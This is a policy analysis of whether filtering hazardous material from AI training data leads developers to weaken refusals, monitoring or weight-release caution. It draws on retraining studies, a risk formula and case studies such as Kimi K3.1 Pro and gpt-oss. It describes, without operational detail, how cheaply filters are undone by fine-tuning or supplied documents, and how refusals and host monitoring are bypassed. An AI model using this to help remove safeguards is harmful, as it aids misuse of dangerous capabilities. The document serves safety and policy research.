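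Finding the text could cost an attacker much more than the computing. The weapons-related test and its accompanying documents cost their creators over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something similar. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than these fairly harmless papers, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good that text would have to be.

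Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the data is easy to find. They trained protein language models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The widest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the sequences.

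Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly changed their results on other proteins. The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's lost performance cost $47 to $79 in computing in the most expensive case. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would also pay little for data.

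Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter permits, closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better, but the filtered model had become more useful for work on viruses without any more viral data.

Another study found that retraining can work far faster than in *Deep Ignorance*. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data in *DETER*. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered comparison model. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, the computing would cost less than a cent.

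The 100,000 and 305 million token figures differ partly because the studies used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked hard factual questions. The models and subjects also differed. So 100,000 tokens probably overstates how easily useful knowledge returns. But filtering could protect less than the 305 million figure suggests, because a different attack might work better, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

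Developers can make retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi regularly interrupted pre-training to push the model away from predicting some of the removed documents correctly. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens to retrain the largest model, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This method is promising, although that is still a small amount of data. O'Brien and colleagues instead added false biology documents to the training data, which brought no clear improvement over filtering alone. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

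### Larger models

All these models are much smaller than the ones that worry people most, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the model trained with individual tokens removed, and about one-thirtieth to match the one trained with whole documents removed. Both gaps grew with model size.

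Maiwald and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. They scored predictions about mutations on a scale from 0 (no agreement with experiments) to 1 (perfect agreement). Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and a filtered model's by 0.071, so the gap grew even though both models improved. A developer who compares only the filtered and unfiltered versions of each new model could think its filter was getting stronger while the filtered models were becoming more dangerous.

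The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, models with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens of retraining at every size.

The cost rises with model size because every step takes more computing on a larger model. At the same prices, the most expensive recovery would cost roughly $1 for a protein model with 150 million parameters and $14 for one with 650 million, compared with $47 to $79 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can retrain a model already has the computers and skills, and can continue for a few thousand more steps at little extra cost.

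### How far the other safeguards could weaken

A simple formula shows how strong a filter has to be before a developer can relax its other safeguards without increasing the risk. It is only an illustration:

risk = *N* × *b* × *c* × *L*

*N* is the number of attempts at misuse in a year. *b* is the chance that the other safeguards fail to stop an attempt, *c* is the chance that the model can then give the help the attacker needs, and *L* is the average loss when it does.

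Filtering lowers *c* from *c*₀ to *c*₁. If attempts and losses stay the same, the risk returns to its original level once *b* has risen by a factor of *c*₀/*c*₁. For example, if a filter halves the model's ability to help, the whole gain is lost once the other safeguards fail twice as often.

The formula also gives the offset. If *b* rises from *b*₀ to *b*₁, then

offset = (*b*₁/*b*₀ − 1) / (*c*₀/*c*₁ − 1).

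Suppose the other safeguards fail 5 per cent of the time, so *b* is 5 per cent. As an example of a weak filter, suppose *c* falls from 0.905 to 0.810, the hacking scores that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro without and with its safety measures. A rise in *b* to 5.6 per cent would then cancel the gain. If a strong filter cuts *c* from 0.60 to 0.06, *b* can rise tenfold, to 50 per cent, before the risk returns to its old level. The table adds a filter like Anthropic's, using the model's lead over guessing as a stand-in for *c*.

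| Filter | *c*₀/*c*₁ | *b* at which the gain is gone | Offset if *b* doubles to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.905 to 0.810) | 1.12 | 5.6% | 8.5 |
| Removes a third of the lead over guessing | 1.5 | 7.5% | 2.0 |
| Strong (0.60 to 0.06) | 10 | 50% | 0.11 |

The same relaxation can therefore do almost no harm or a lot, depending on the filter. If *b* doubles to 10 per cent, a developer with the strong filter loses a ninth of its gain and is still much safer than before filtering. With the weak filter, the added risk is eight times the gain.

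A developer with a weak filter might not notice that relaxing its other safeguards had cancelled the gain. It would have to run about 22,000 test attacks on each version of its safeguards to distinguish a failure rate of 5.0 per cent from one of 5.6 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. A few dozen would be enough to distinguish 5 per cent from 50 per cent.

Failure rates can also change by much more than this by accident. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, a little extra training on school mathematics made one model comply with harmful requests 24 times as often, more than twice the increase needed to cancel even the strong filter's gain.

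The calculation covers only the filtered subject. If *b* doubles for every kind of request, the risk from fraud doubles as well.

### When the developer overestimates the filter

Suppose a developer believes in the tenfold fall and relaxes its other safeguards so that *b* rises from 0.05 to 0.50, expecting the risk to stay the same. But it also lets customers fine-tune the hosted model, and an attacker uses fine-tuning to undo the filter, which puts *c* back at 0.60. Before filtering, the chance that an attempt got dangerous help was 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent. It is now 0.50 × 0.60, or 30 per cent, which is ten times what it would have been if the developer had never filtered.

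In this example, the risk rose entirely because the developer relaxed the other safeguards, relying on a result that applied only to the unmodified model. If the developer had kept *b* at 5 per cent, the risk would have been the same as before filtering.

A few attackers who can undo the filter are enough to cause a problem. Suppose they account for one attempt in ten, and that the other safeguards are equally likely to fail against everyone. The gain is then gone once *b* reaches about 26 per cent, instead of 50. If *b* rises to 50 per cent, the risk is 1.9 times what it was before filtering.

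Even a careful developer would wrongly conclude that *c* had fallen almost to zero if it looked only at the hidden-options score in *Deep Ignorance*. To choose a safe level for *b*, the developer needs the value of *c* for whatever a determined attacker would do.

### Publishing the weights

An open-weight release pushes *b* towards 1 for a capable attacker, and for anyone who downloads that attacker's modified copy. If the other safeguards failed 5 per cent of the time while the weights were private, *b* rises twentyfold. To keep the risk the same, the filter has to cut *c* by the same factor, for example from 0.60 to 0.03.

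None of the filters in the illustration does that. Compared with keeping the weights private and using no filter, publishing them with the strong filter doubles the risk. With the filter that removes a third of the lead over guessing, the risk is 13 times as high, and with the weak one it is 18 times as high. If attackers undo the strong filter after publication, the risk is 20 times as high.

The fall in *c* also has to last, even if someone later finds a cheaper way to retrain the model or publishes good documents for doing so. No filter tested so far has produced a twentyfold fall that survives both retraining and supplied documents. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the strongest defences for an open-weight release, but tell developers not to rely on it alone.

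The required factor depends on how often the other safeguards failed. If they already failed 40 per cent of the time, a filter would only have to cut *c* by a factor of 2.5 to make up for publishing the weights. The developer with the best monitoring and refusals gives up the most protection in an open-weight release, so it needs the best filter to justify one.

For a developer that would have published the weights anyway, *b* is close to 1 with or without the filter. Even the weak filter then reduces the risk by about a tenth, and substitution cancels none of that gain.

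### How the real risk could differ

A test score is only a rough guide to *c*. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the attacker needs the model's help with every one, and the test score is the chance of success at each step. The weak filter lowers that chance from 0.905 to 0.810, which cuts the chance of completing all ten steps by a factor of three, from 37 to 12 per cent. *b* could then rise to 15 per cent, rather than 5.6, before the gain was cancelled. But if the attacker can retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere, the filter makes much less difference. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no test yet links scores on protein models to actual biological risk.

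The number of attempts could also change. A powerful model with public weights may attract people who would never have tried to get past a hosted model's monitoring. If attempts double, a developer with the strong filter can let *b* rise only to 25 per cent. Attempts could instead fall if attackers hear that the model is filtered and choose another one, although some of the risk would then move to that model.

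The most serious difficulty is that *b* and *c* are not independent, because the people who can get past refusals and monitoring are often the same people who can undo a filter. Suppose one attempt in twenty comes from a skilled attacker who always gets through, and no one else ever does, so *b* is 5 per cent. The strong filter cuts *c* from 0.60 to 0.06 for everyone else, but it stays at 0.60 for the skilled attackers because they supply the missing documents. Averaged over all attempts, *c* falls about sevenfold, but the risk doesn't fall at all, because the filter works only against people the other safeguards were already stopping.

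If the developer relaxes and lets half of the unskilled attackers through, the filter becomes useful because it denies them most of the help they want. The risk still nearly doubles, even though the simple formula put this filter's break-even point at about the same *b*.

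## What developers of filtered models have done with refusals, monitoring and release

No filter tested so far is strong enough to make up for losing good refusals and monitoring, so it matters whether developers have dropped these safeguards because they filtered their training data. Seven releases between 2024 and November 2026 offer some evidence. Four were filtered models. The other three, which have no recorded filtering of a hazardous subject, are useful for comparison.

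| Model | Material removed | Refusals and monitoring | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Many viral proteins | Filtering was the main safeguard | Public |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | Genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Filtering was the main safeguard | Public |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Material on weapons of mass destruction | Refusal training, plus tests on a version retrained for misuse | Public, after a delay for more tests |
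| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | None announced | Safeguards allowed offensive hacking | Public 10 days after launch |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, 2026) | None announced; Z.ai added security training | Vetted partners tested it first | Delayed because of hacking risk |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | None mentioned | Extra safety training because the weights would be open | Public at launch |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October 2026) | Security material from later training | Still trained to refuse | Public 12 days after launch |

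### Biological models

ESM3-open works with proteins and Evo 2 with DNA. Users give these models a biological sequence instead of a question, so the usual refusal training hardly applies. A developer who hosted such a model could monitor it by screening the sequences people submit, but publishing the weights removes that option. Filtering is then the main safeguard left, and Maiwald and colleagues call it "the safeguard of choice" for such models.

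Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, from its training data. The data still included viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3-open's developers removed a large set of viral proteins, which made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed its results on other proteins. Both teams wanted to keep a freely available model from helping someone design a dangerous virus.

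Other researchers have since retrained Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some abilities that people could misuse. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the filter's effect the retraining undid.

Filtering may have made both teams more comfortable about publishing, but biologists usually publish specialised models anyway. Many of the researchers behind ESM3 had earlier built ESM-2 at Meta and published its weights without a virus filter. With ESM3 they added a filter and also restricted release, whereas substitution would have meant relaxing other safeguards because of the filter. EvolutionaryScale published only a small version, with 1.4 billion parameters, and kept the largest one, with 98 billion, on its own service.

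### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss, a pair of language models it published in August 2025, and also trained the models to refuse harmful requests. The filters, which it had already built for GPT-4o, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Before release, OpenAI's staff simulated an attack by retraining the larger model to be as useful as they could make it for biological threats and hacking. They also let it browse the web while it worked on biology. The model still stayed below the level of danger that the company's safety framework calls High. The test covered a filter's two main weaknesses, retraining and access to outside documents, so OpenAI did not have to take its filter on trust.

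OpenAI used the same filters on GPT-4o and gpt-oss but published only gpt-oss's weights, so having a filter was not enough to make it publish. Of the four filtered models, gpt-oss is still the one where an outsider might most easily suspect that filtering replaced other safeguards, because it was the first language model whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2 in 2019.

Competition is a simpler explanation. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In July he postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests. A company that had grown careless because of its filter would have had little reason to do that.

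The filter could still have affected the decision. An unfiltered version might have reached High in the same test, in which case OpenAI would have kept it private. To find out, OpenAI would have had to test an unfiltered version, and it released no such result.

### Moonshot before it announced any filtering

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, provides the best comparison because it published two versions of one model about three months apart and announced filtering only for the later one.

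Moonshot unveiled the earlier version, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computers to meet demand, but Scientific American reported that the company still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Publishing them would let other companies run the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot kept to that date. The model's licence let anyone modify it.

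NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking work. Two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, released these findings on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

They also found that K3 was not especially good at it. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which NIST describes as a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model starts by reproducing a crash, and the last stage is to make the browser run code the attacker chooses. K3 did not reach that stage on any of the flaws. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on 20 of them on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

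This weakness may have come from an unplanned gap in K3's training data. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. K3 could then have learned to program well without learning to attack software. This explanation is conjecture and depends on Kratsios's allegation being true. If it is right, K3 was something like a filtered model by accident. Its low score of 33.3 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test rose soon after the company trained it further.

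Moonshot did have some monitoring. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a content filter was active, and through another company that hosted the published weights without one. Anyone could avoid Moonshot's checks by using a different host.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more post-training, covering hundreds of kinds of tasks.

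As this training grew, so did the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter account of the launch, reports that Moonshot traced the increase to two sources. One was security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

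The removal started only after K3's original pre-training, so K3.1 Pro, which is built on K3, inherits whatever K3 learned about security at that stage. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered from the start, and its models never learned most of the filtered subject. Taking away practice tasks may also leave a model with knowledge that it can't yet use well, and teaching it to use that knowledge is probably easier than teaching it the subject from scratch.

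Moonshot measured the filter's effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model supplied. Within three attempts, it solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks without the filter and 81.0 per cent with it. K3 had scored 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the filter removed only about a sixth of the gain from later training.

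The gap would shrink further for an attacker who kept trying. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, Moonshot's figures would imply a success rate of about 54 per cent per attempt without the filter and 43 per cent with it. After six attempts instead of three, the attacker would have succeeded on 99 per cent of tasks without the filter and 96 per cent with it. The real gap should close more slowly, because some tasks would surely be too hard for the attacker however many attempts they made.

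Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The Indian Express reported that the company did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old programs that rarely get a security review.

On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. An unfiltered K3.1 Pro would therefore have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, and the filtered one was slightly worse. If DeepSeek's model is as good as Moonshot's figures suggest, K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. But each new open model raises the level that the next developer can call normal, so this argument keeps getting easier to make.

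### What happened after the launch

The weights appeared on time. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they were on the hosting site Hugging Face on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. The licence lets people modify and redistribute the model. According to Metro Libre, it has two special conditions, both commercial. Large hosting businesses need an agreement with Moonshot, and very successful products must display the model's name.

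No independent check of the two hacking scores seems to have appeared by the second week of November. Outsiders can now test the published filtered model, although they would need to recreate Moonshot's internal test or use a public one. They cannot verify the 9.5-point effect that Moonshot reports for the filter, because the company has not released the unfiltered comparison model.

Publication also bears on O'Brien's argument with his critic, who expected Moonshot to publish a weaker model than the one it had demonstrated. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, says the model came first among open models and thirteenth overall in a public ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions. That makes it a capable model, though perhaps not as close to the best closed models as Moonshot advertised. The ranking doesn't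 settle the critic's prediction, because users may have reached the model through Moonshot's service rather than by running the published weights.

The published files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is far too much for an ordinary home computer. Most users will need a company to host the model. That company could monitor what they do, but Agarwal's audit of K3 shows that not every host does.

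Moonshot still trained the model to refuse. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model almost always refuses direct harmful requests but that its refusals are easily bypassed. It is unknown whether Moonshot put more or less work into refusals than it had for K3, and Maier's account of the launch mentions no change to refusals or monitoring.

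### Two developers who took other precautions

Z.ai, another Chinese company, did the opposite of Moonshot when it trained GLM-5.3, adding data and exercises that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model learned to find them, but it also became much better at exploiting them than the company had intended, more than doubling its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights because of the risk.

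In a table that IT之家 reproduces, apparently from Moonshot, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4 on ExploitBench and K3.1 Pro scores 74.7. On Moonshot's internal test, the scores are 57.1 and 81.0. So the unfiltered model that Z.ai held back was weaker at hacking than the filtered model that Moonshot published within a fortnight.

That is a comparison between two companies with different habits, so it doesn't show substitution. It has the same fault as comparing people who buy safer brakes with people who don't. Moonshot had already published K3 within ten days, with no announced filter and with safeguards that let hacking requests through. It would probably have moved faster than Z.ai in any case.

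Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model additional safety post-training because open weights bring their own risks. Meta also checked the model against its own safety framework and reported that it met the thresholds for release. Unlike K3.1 Pro, the model can run on two powerful desktop computers, so users don't need a hosting company.

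The announcement does not mention data filtering, so Meta's choice is not evidence of what a company does after filtering, but it gives a rough idea of what a company might do otherwise. If planning to publish a model is normally a reason to train refusals harder, then a developer that filters and skips the extra training may have substituted filtering for that training, even if its refusals are no worse than before. The loss would be limited, since a capable attacker can remove refusals from a published model.

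### Whether filtering caused any of these releases

Moonshot was publishing weights before it announced this filtering, so filtering cannot explain why it is an open-weight developer. Filtering didn't make the company release weights faster either. K3's weights came out 10 days after the model's launch, while K3.1 Pro's, with the filter, took 12 days.

Government evaluators found in July that K3's safeguards let hacking requests through. If somebody finds the same fault in K3.1 Pro, we will learn little about how filtering affects refusals, because the fault existed before the filtering.

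There is a better argument for substitution in Moonshot's case, which K3's history does not rule out. K3 solved a third of the tasks on the company's hacking test, whereas an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have solved nine-tenths. A company willing to publish the weaker model might hesitate over the stronger one. Moonshot's stated aim suggests that it has a limit, and it presented the filter as part of how it stayed within it. If Moonshot would have kept the unfiltered model private for exceeding that limit, then filtering caused this release, though not the company's general openness.

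The published figures don't show whether the unfiltered model would have outperformed the closed models, because neither test has scores for both. On ExploitBench, the closed models in the table score between 83 and 100 and the filtered model scores 74.7, but the table has no score for the unfiltered model. The internal test has a score for the unfiltered model but none for the closed ones.

Proposed export controls might also have given Moonshot a reason to filter. The Indian Express reports that, about a week before the launch, China proposed controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment. Moonshot has not said that it filtered because of these rules, and it must have trained most of the model before they appeared. But if a company filters so that a regulator will let it keep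 publishing, that would also be a kind of substitution, because the filter makes publication possible.

How much harm this would have done depends on what Moonshot would otherwise have done with the model. If it would have published the unfiltered version, the filter reduced the risk a little without giving up any protection. If it would have kept the model on its own service, the harm depends on how good its safeguards there were. Judging by K3, they may have been weak against hacking, so publication would have given up little protection. They may have been stronger for biology and other subjects, which the filter did not cover, so publication would have given up more protection in those areas.

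Developers of biological models usually publish them, which is enough to explain why these ones were published. Competition and a demanding test explain the release of gpt-oss at least as well as its filter does. None of the four filtered releases clearly shows a developer substituting filtering for other safeguards, but only Moonshot's refusals and release dates allow even a rough comparison of the same company before and after filtering.

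### Evidence that would show substitution

The most convincing evidence of risk compensation would be a changed plan. For example, a company's records might show that it had decided in March to keep a model's weights private, but reversed that decision by June after seeing how the filtered model scored. Nobody would then need to guess what the company would have done without the filter. Any large company keeps records of such decisions, but outsiders normally see them only through a court case, an official inquiry or a whistleblower.

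If a company has a fixed rule for publishing models, tests of an unfiltered comparison model could also show that filtering determined the decision to publish. This would be the case if the unfiltered model broke the rule and the filtered one satisfied it. Such a result would not prove that publishing was a mistake, since a rule that allows a safer model and forbids a more dangerous one may be working as intended.

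Weaker refusals are harder to trace to a filter, because a company changes many things between one model and the next. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing filtered and unfiltered subjects within the same company, much as road-safety researchers compared states with and without a seat-belt law. In an invented example, a company filters out material on hacking but not on biology. Its old model refused 90 per cent of harmful hacking requests and 95 per cent of harmful biology requests. The new model refuses 75 and 94 per cent. Refusals fell by 15 points on hacking and 1 point on biology, so about 14 points of the fall need an explanation specific to hacking.

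Risk compensation is one such explanation, but filtering could also have reduced refusals directly. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can make it easier or harder for a model to learn to refuse, depending on how the developer filters. Refusals could therefore fall even if the company worked just as hard on them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know, for both the old model and the new one, how many refusal examples on hacking the company used and how long its testers spent trying to get past the model's refusals.

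Almost all the useful evidence about monitoring is inside the company, including where it set its classifiers' thresholds, how many requests it blocked on each subject, and how many people reviewed the doubtful ones. Even when outsiders can see that a company relaxed its monitoring, they need to know why before they can call it substitution. Anthropic's August update, which diverted far fewer biology questions to a weaker model, is probably not an example because, according to Jerry Wei, the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons.

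## Commitments that would stop filtering from replacing other safeguards

Outsiders rarely learn why a company relaxed a safeguard, and by the time they do, the weights may already be public. A company could instead promise in advance how far it will let data filtering affect its other safeguards. Five commitments would cover weaker refusals, looser monitoring and earlier release of weights:

1. *Minimum levels.* The developer keeps refusals and monitoring at or above a fixed standard, however good it thinks its filter is.
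2. *Tested credit.* It lowers that standard only as far as the worst result from attacks on the filtered model justifies.
3. *Tamper test.* It does not publish weights on the strength of a filter until outsiders have tested how hard the filter is to undo.
4. *Change log.* It publishes every change to a safeguard between one version of a model and the next, with the reason.
5. *Comparison model.* It trains an unfiltered comparison model and lets an auditor see the results for both.

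### Minimum levels for refusals and monitoring

Committing to a minimum standard for refusals and monitoring stops a developer from relaxing them once the filter is in place. The standard should be based on results rather than effort, because a developer can use as many refusal examples as before and still get a worse model. For instance, a developer might promise that its refusals and monitoring together will stop at least 95 per cent of the attacks in an outside group's secret test. The group should repeat the test after a little further training on harmless data, since the models in *Safety Pretraining* looked almost equally safe until they were fine-tuned on school mathematics.

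Outside testers can check refusals by sending requests to the hosted model. To check monitoring, they need the company to let them send fake attacks without losing their accounts and to tell them which ones the staff noticed. Maintaining these safeguards means paying reviewers, using computing power, and leaving some biologists without an answer, and these same burdens tempt a developer to relax.

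A developer can most easily evade the commitment by setting the minimum too low. If it already stops 99 per cent of attacks and promises 95, it can let five times as many through and still keep its promise. By the break-even formula, that would cancel the benefit of any filter that cuts the model's dangerous help by less than four-fifths. A minimum tied to the previous model's results would limit how far safeguards could weaken, but it would also give the developer a reason not to score too high on the first model. A developer could also reach 95 per cent by refusing nearly everything, so it should also publish how often it refuses ordinary requests.

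### Credit only for what survives an attack

Tested credit addresses the problem of developers trusting a filter too much. Suppose the other safeguards fail 5 per cent of the time, and an unfiltered model would give dangerous help in 60 per cent of the attempts that get past them. The table uses invented results for the filtered model.

| How the testers attack the filtered model | Attempts that get dangerous help | Failure rate of other safeguards at which the whole gain is gone |
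|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 6% | 50% |
| Questions with the missing documents supplied | 25% | 12% |
| Retraining, then supplying documents | 45% | 6.7% |

A developer that tested only with plain questions would think it could let the other safeguards fail ten times as often. The correct row depends on what an attacker can do. If the weights are private and customers cannot fine-tune the model, the testers should supply documents, and the limit is 12 per cent. If customers can fine-tune the model, or a thief could plausibly steal the weights, the limit is 6.7 per cent. Even these limits are generous, because a developer that reaches them keeps none of the safety the filter added.

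An auditor can check the credit given to filtering by repeating the attacks. A developer that hosts its model would have to give the auditor access to the weights on the developer's own computers. The computing is cheap, since the retraining attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors. Most of the expense is paying people skilled enough to run the attacks well.

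A company could evade the commitment by hiring weak attackers or stopping them early. Even honest tests tend to underestimate what attackers can extract. Anthropic's public record of its policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 self-review, which found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much, but a developer that made the same mistake when testing a filter would give itself too much credit. Developers could reduce this risk by paying testers more when they extract more help from the model. The credit should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because attackers keep finding easier methods.

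### Independent tests before the weights are public

A required tamper test would stop a company from releasing a filtered model untested, a relaxation it could not reverse. Before release, testers would try to restore the missing capability by retraining the model and giving it documents, then report how much money, data and skill this took. Anyone could then check that the report was dated before the release.

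The company has to say beforehand which result would stop the release. Four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, government evaluators reported that its safeguards were weak, and Moonshot still published the weights on schedule. The standard should also cover more than computing, which is usually the cheapest part of undoing a filter.

The commitment delays release, which puts a developer at a disadvantage when a rival is about to publish a similar model. Z.ai accepted this kind of delay for GLM-5.3, so it is at least possible for a commercial developer.

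A company could evade the test by denying that its filter influenced the decision. It could say that it would have published anyway, that better models were already available, or that defenders need open models. Moonshot gave reasons like the last two for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it may have been sincere. A broader rule would avoid the argument about motives by applying the test whenever a company mentions its filter in explaining why a release is safe.

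### A change log and a comparison model

A change log makes it harder to relax a safeguard quietly, and it helps most with monitoring, which is hard for outsiders to see. A useful entry might read: "In March we let more borderline requests through the biology classifier, because the new model's training data were filtered." An auditor could compare the entries with the company's internal settings, and employees would know if an entry were missing.

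The log takes little work to write, but attackers could use a detailed one to decide where to attack. The company could publish the direction of each change and the reason for it, and show the exact thresholds only to the auditor. It could still evade the commitment by giving vague reasons, such as a better user experience, or by launching the model under a new name and claiming that it has no previous version. The auditor should therefore choose which older model to compare the new one with.

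A comparison model provides the figure for the unfiltered model (60 per cent in the example above), which is needed to calculate the credit. It can also show that a company would have kept a model private if it had not filtered the data. On its own, though, it doesn't prevent a company from relaxing other safeguards.

Training a large model twice could double the project's largest expense, but the comparison can be made more cheaply with two smaller models. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so two models a tenth of the size, each trained on a tenth of the data, would together use about 2 per cent of the computing needed for the full one. The auditor would then have to extrapolate to the full-sized model, because the effect of filtering changes with size. A developer that filters only the later stages of training can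 repeat just those stages to make a full-sized comparison more cheaply.

Keeping an unfiltered model is also dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model because it was weaker than other open models, but they withheld the documents they had filtered out. A leading company should restrict access to its unfiltered comparison model and delete it after the tests.

A company that wanted to exaggerate its filter's effect could train the comparison model on extra hazardous material, or attack it more aggressively in testing than the filtered model. The auditor would therefore need both models' training records and should run the same attacks on each.

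### When a minimum preserves useless refusals

Critics could fairly object that fixed minimums force a developer to keep refusing questions after the answers have become harmless. The developer would then have less reason to pay for a good filter.

Tested credit answers most of this, because it lets the minimum fall when the evidence is good enough. A developer would ask to lower the minimum for one subject, show the auditor the worst result its testers obtained, lower the minimum by as much as that result allows, and record the change in the log. A better filter would allow a larger reduction, so the developer would still have a reason to improve it. A biology filter would not change the minimum for fraud or hacking.

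With today's filters the credit would often be small, so many refusals would remain. But needless refusals often have nothing to do with filtering. If a classifier blocks a harmless question because of its wording, the company can build a more precise classifier that stops just as many attacks. Anthropic's August update to Claude Fable 5 diverted far fewer biology questions without relying on data filtering. The minimum should therefore be based on how many attacks succeed, so that developers remain free to turn away fewer harmless users.

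Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers some support for critics of fixed requirements. It explains that Anthropic used to list the controls required at each future level of capability, found this too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make for its system's safety. A fixed list can become outdated, but a developer that only has to make one overall argument can let a filter stand in for almost any other safeguard.

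### What companies and regulators already ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has this weakness. The European Commission divides the code into three chapters, and the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

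According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must judge whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable before they deploy it. If not, they must reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and filtering the training data is one appropriate way to do so. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists filtering alongside changing a model's behaviour and opening access in stages. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before they put it on the market.

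A developer can pass an overall test of this kind with a strong filter and weak refusals, or the other way round, which is sensible if it has estimated the total risk correctly. If it overestimates the filter, it will judge an unacceptable risk acceptable. A separate minimum for each safeguard would limit the damage from that mistake. The report to the AI Office could include the evidence for tested credit if officials asked for it.

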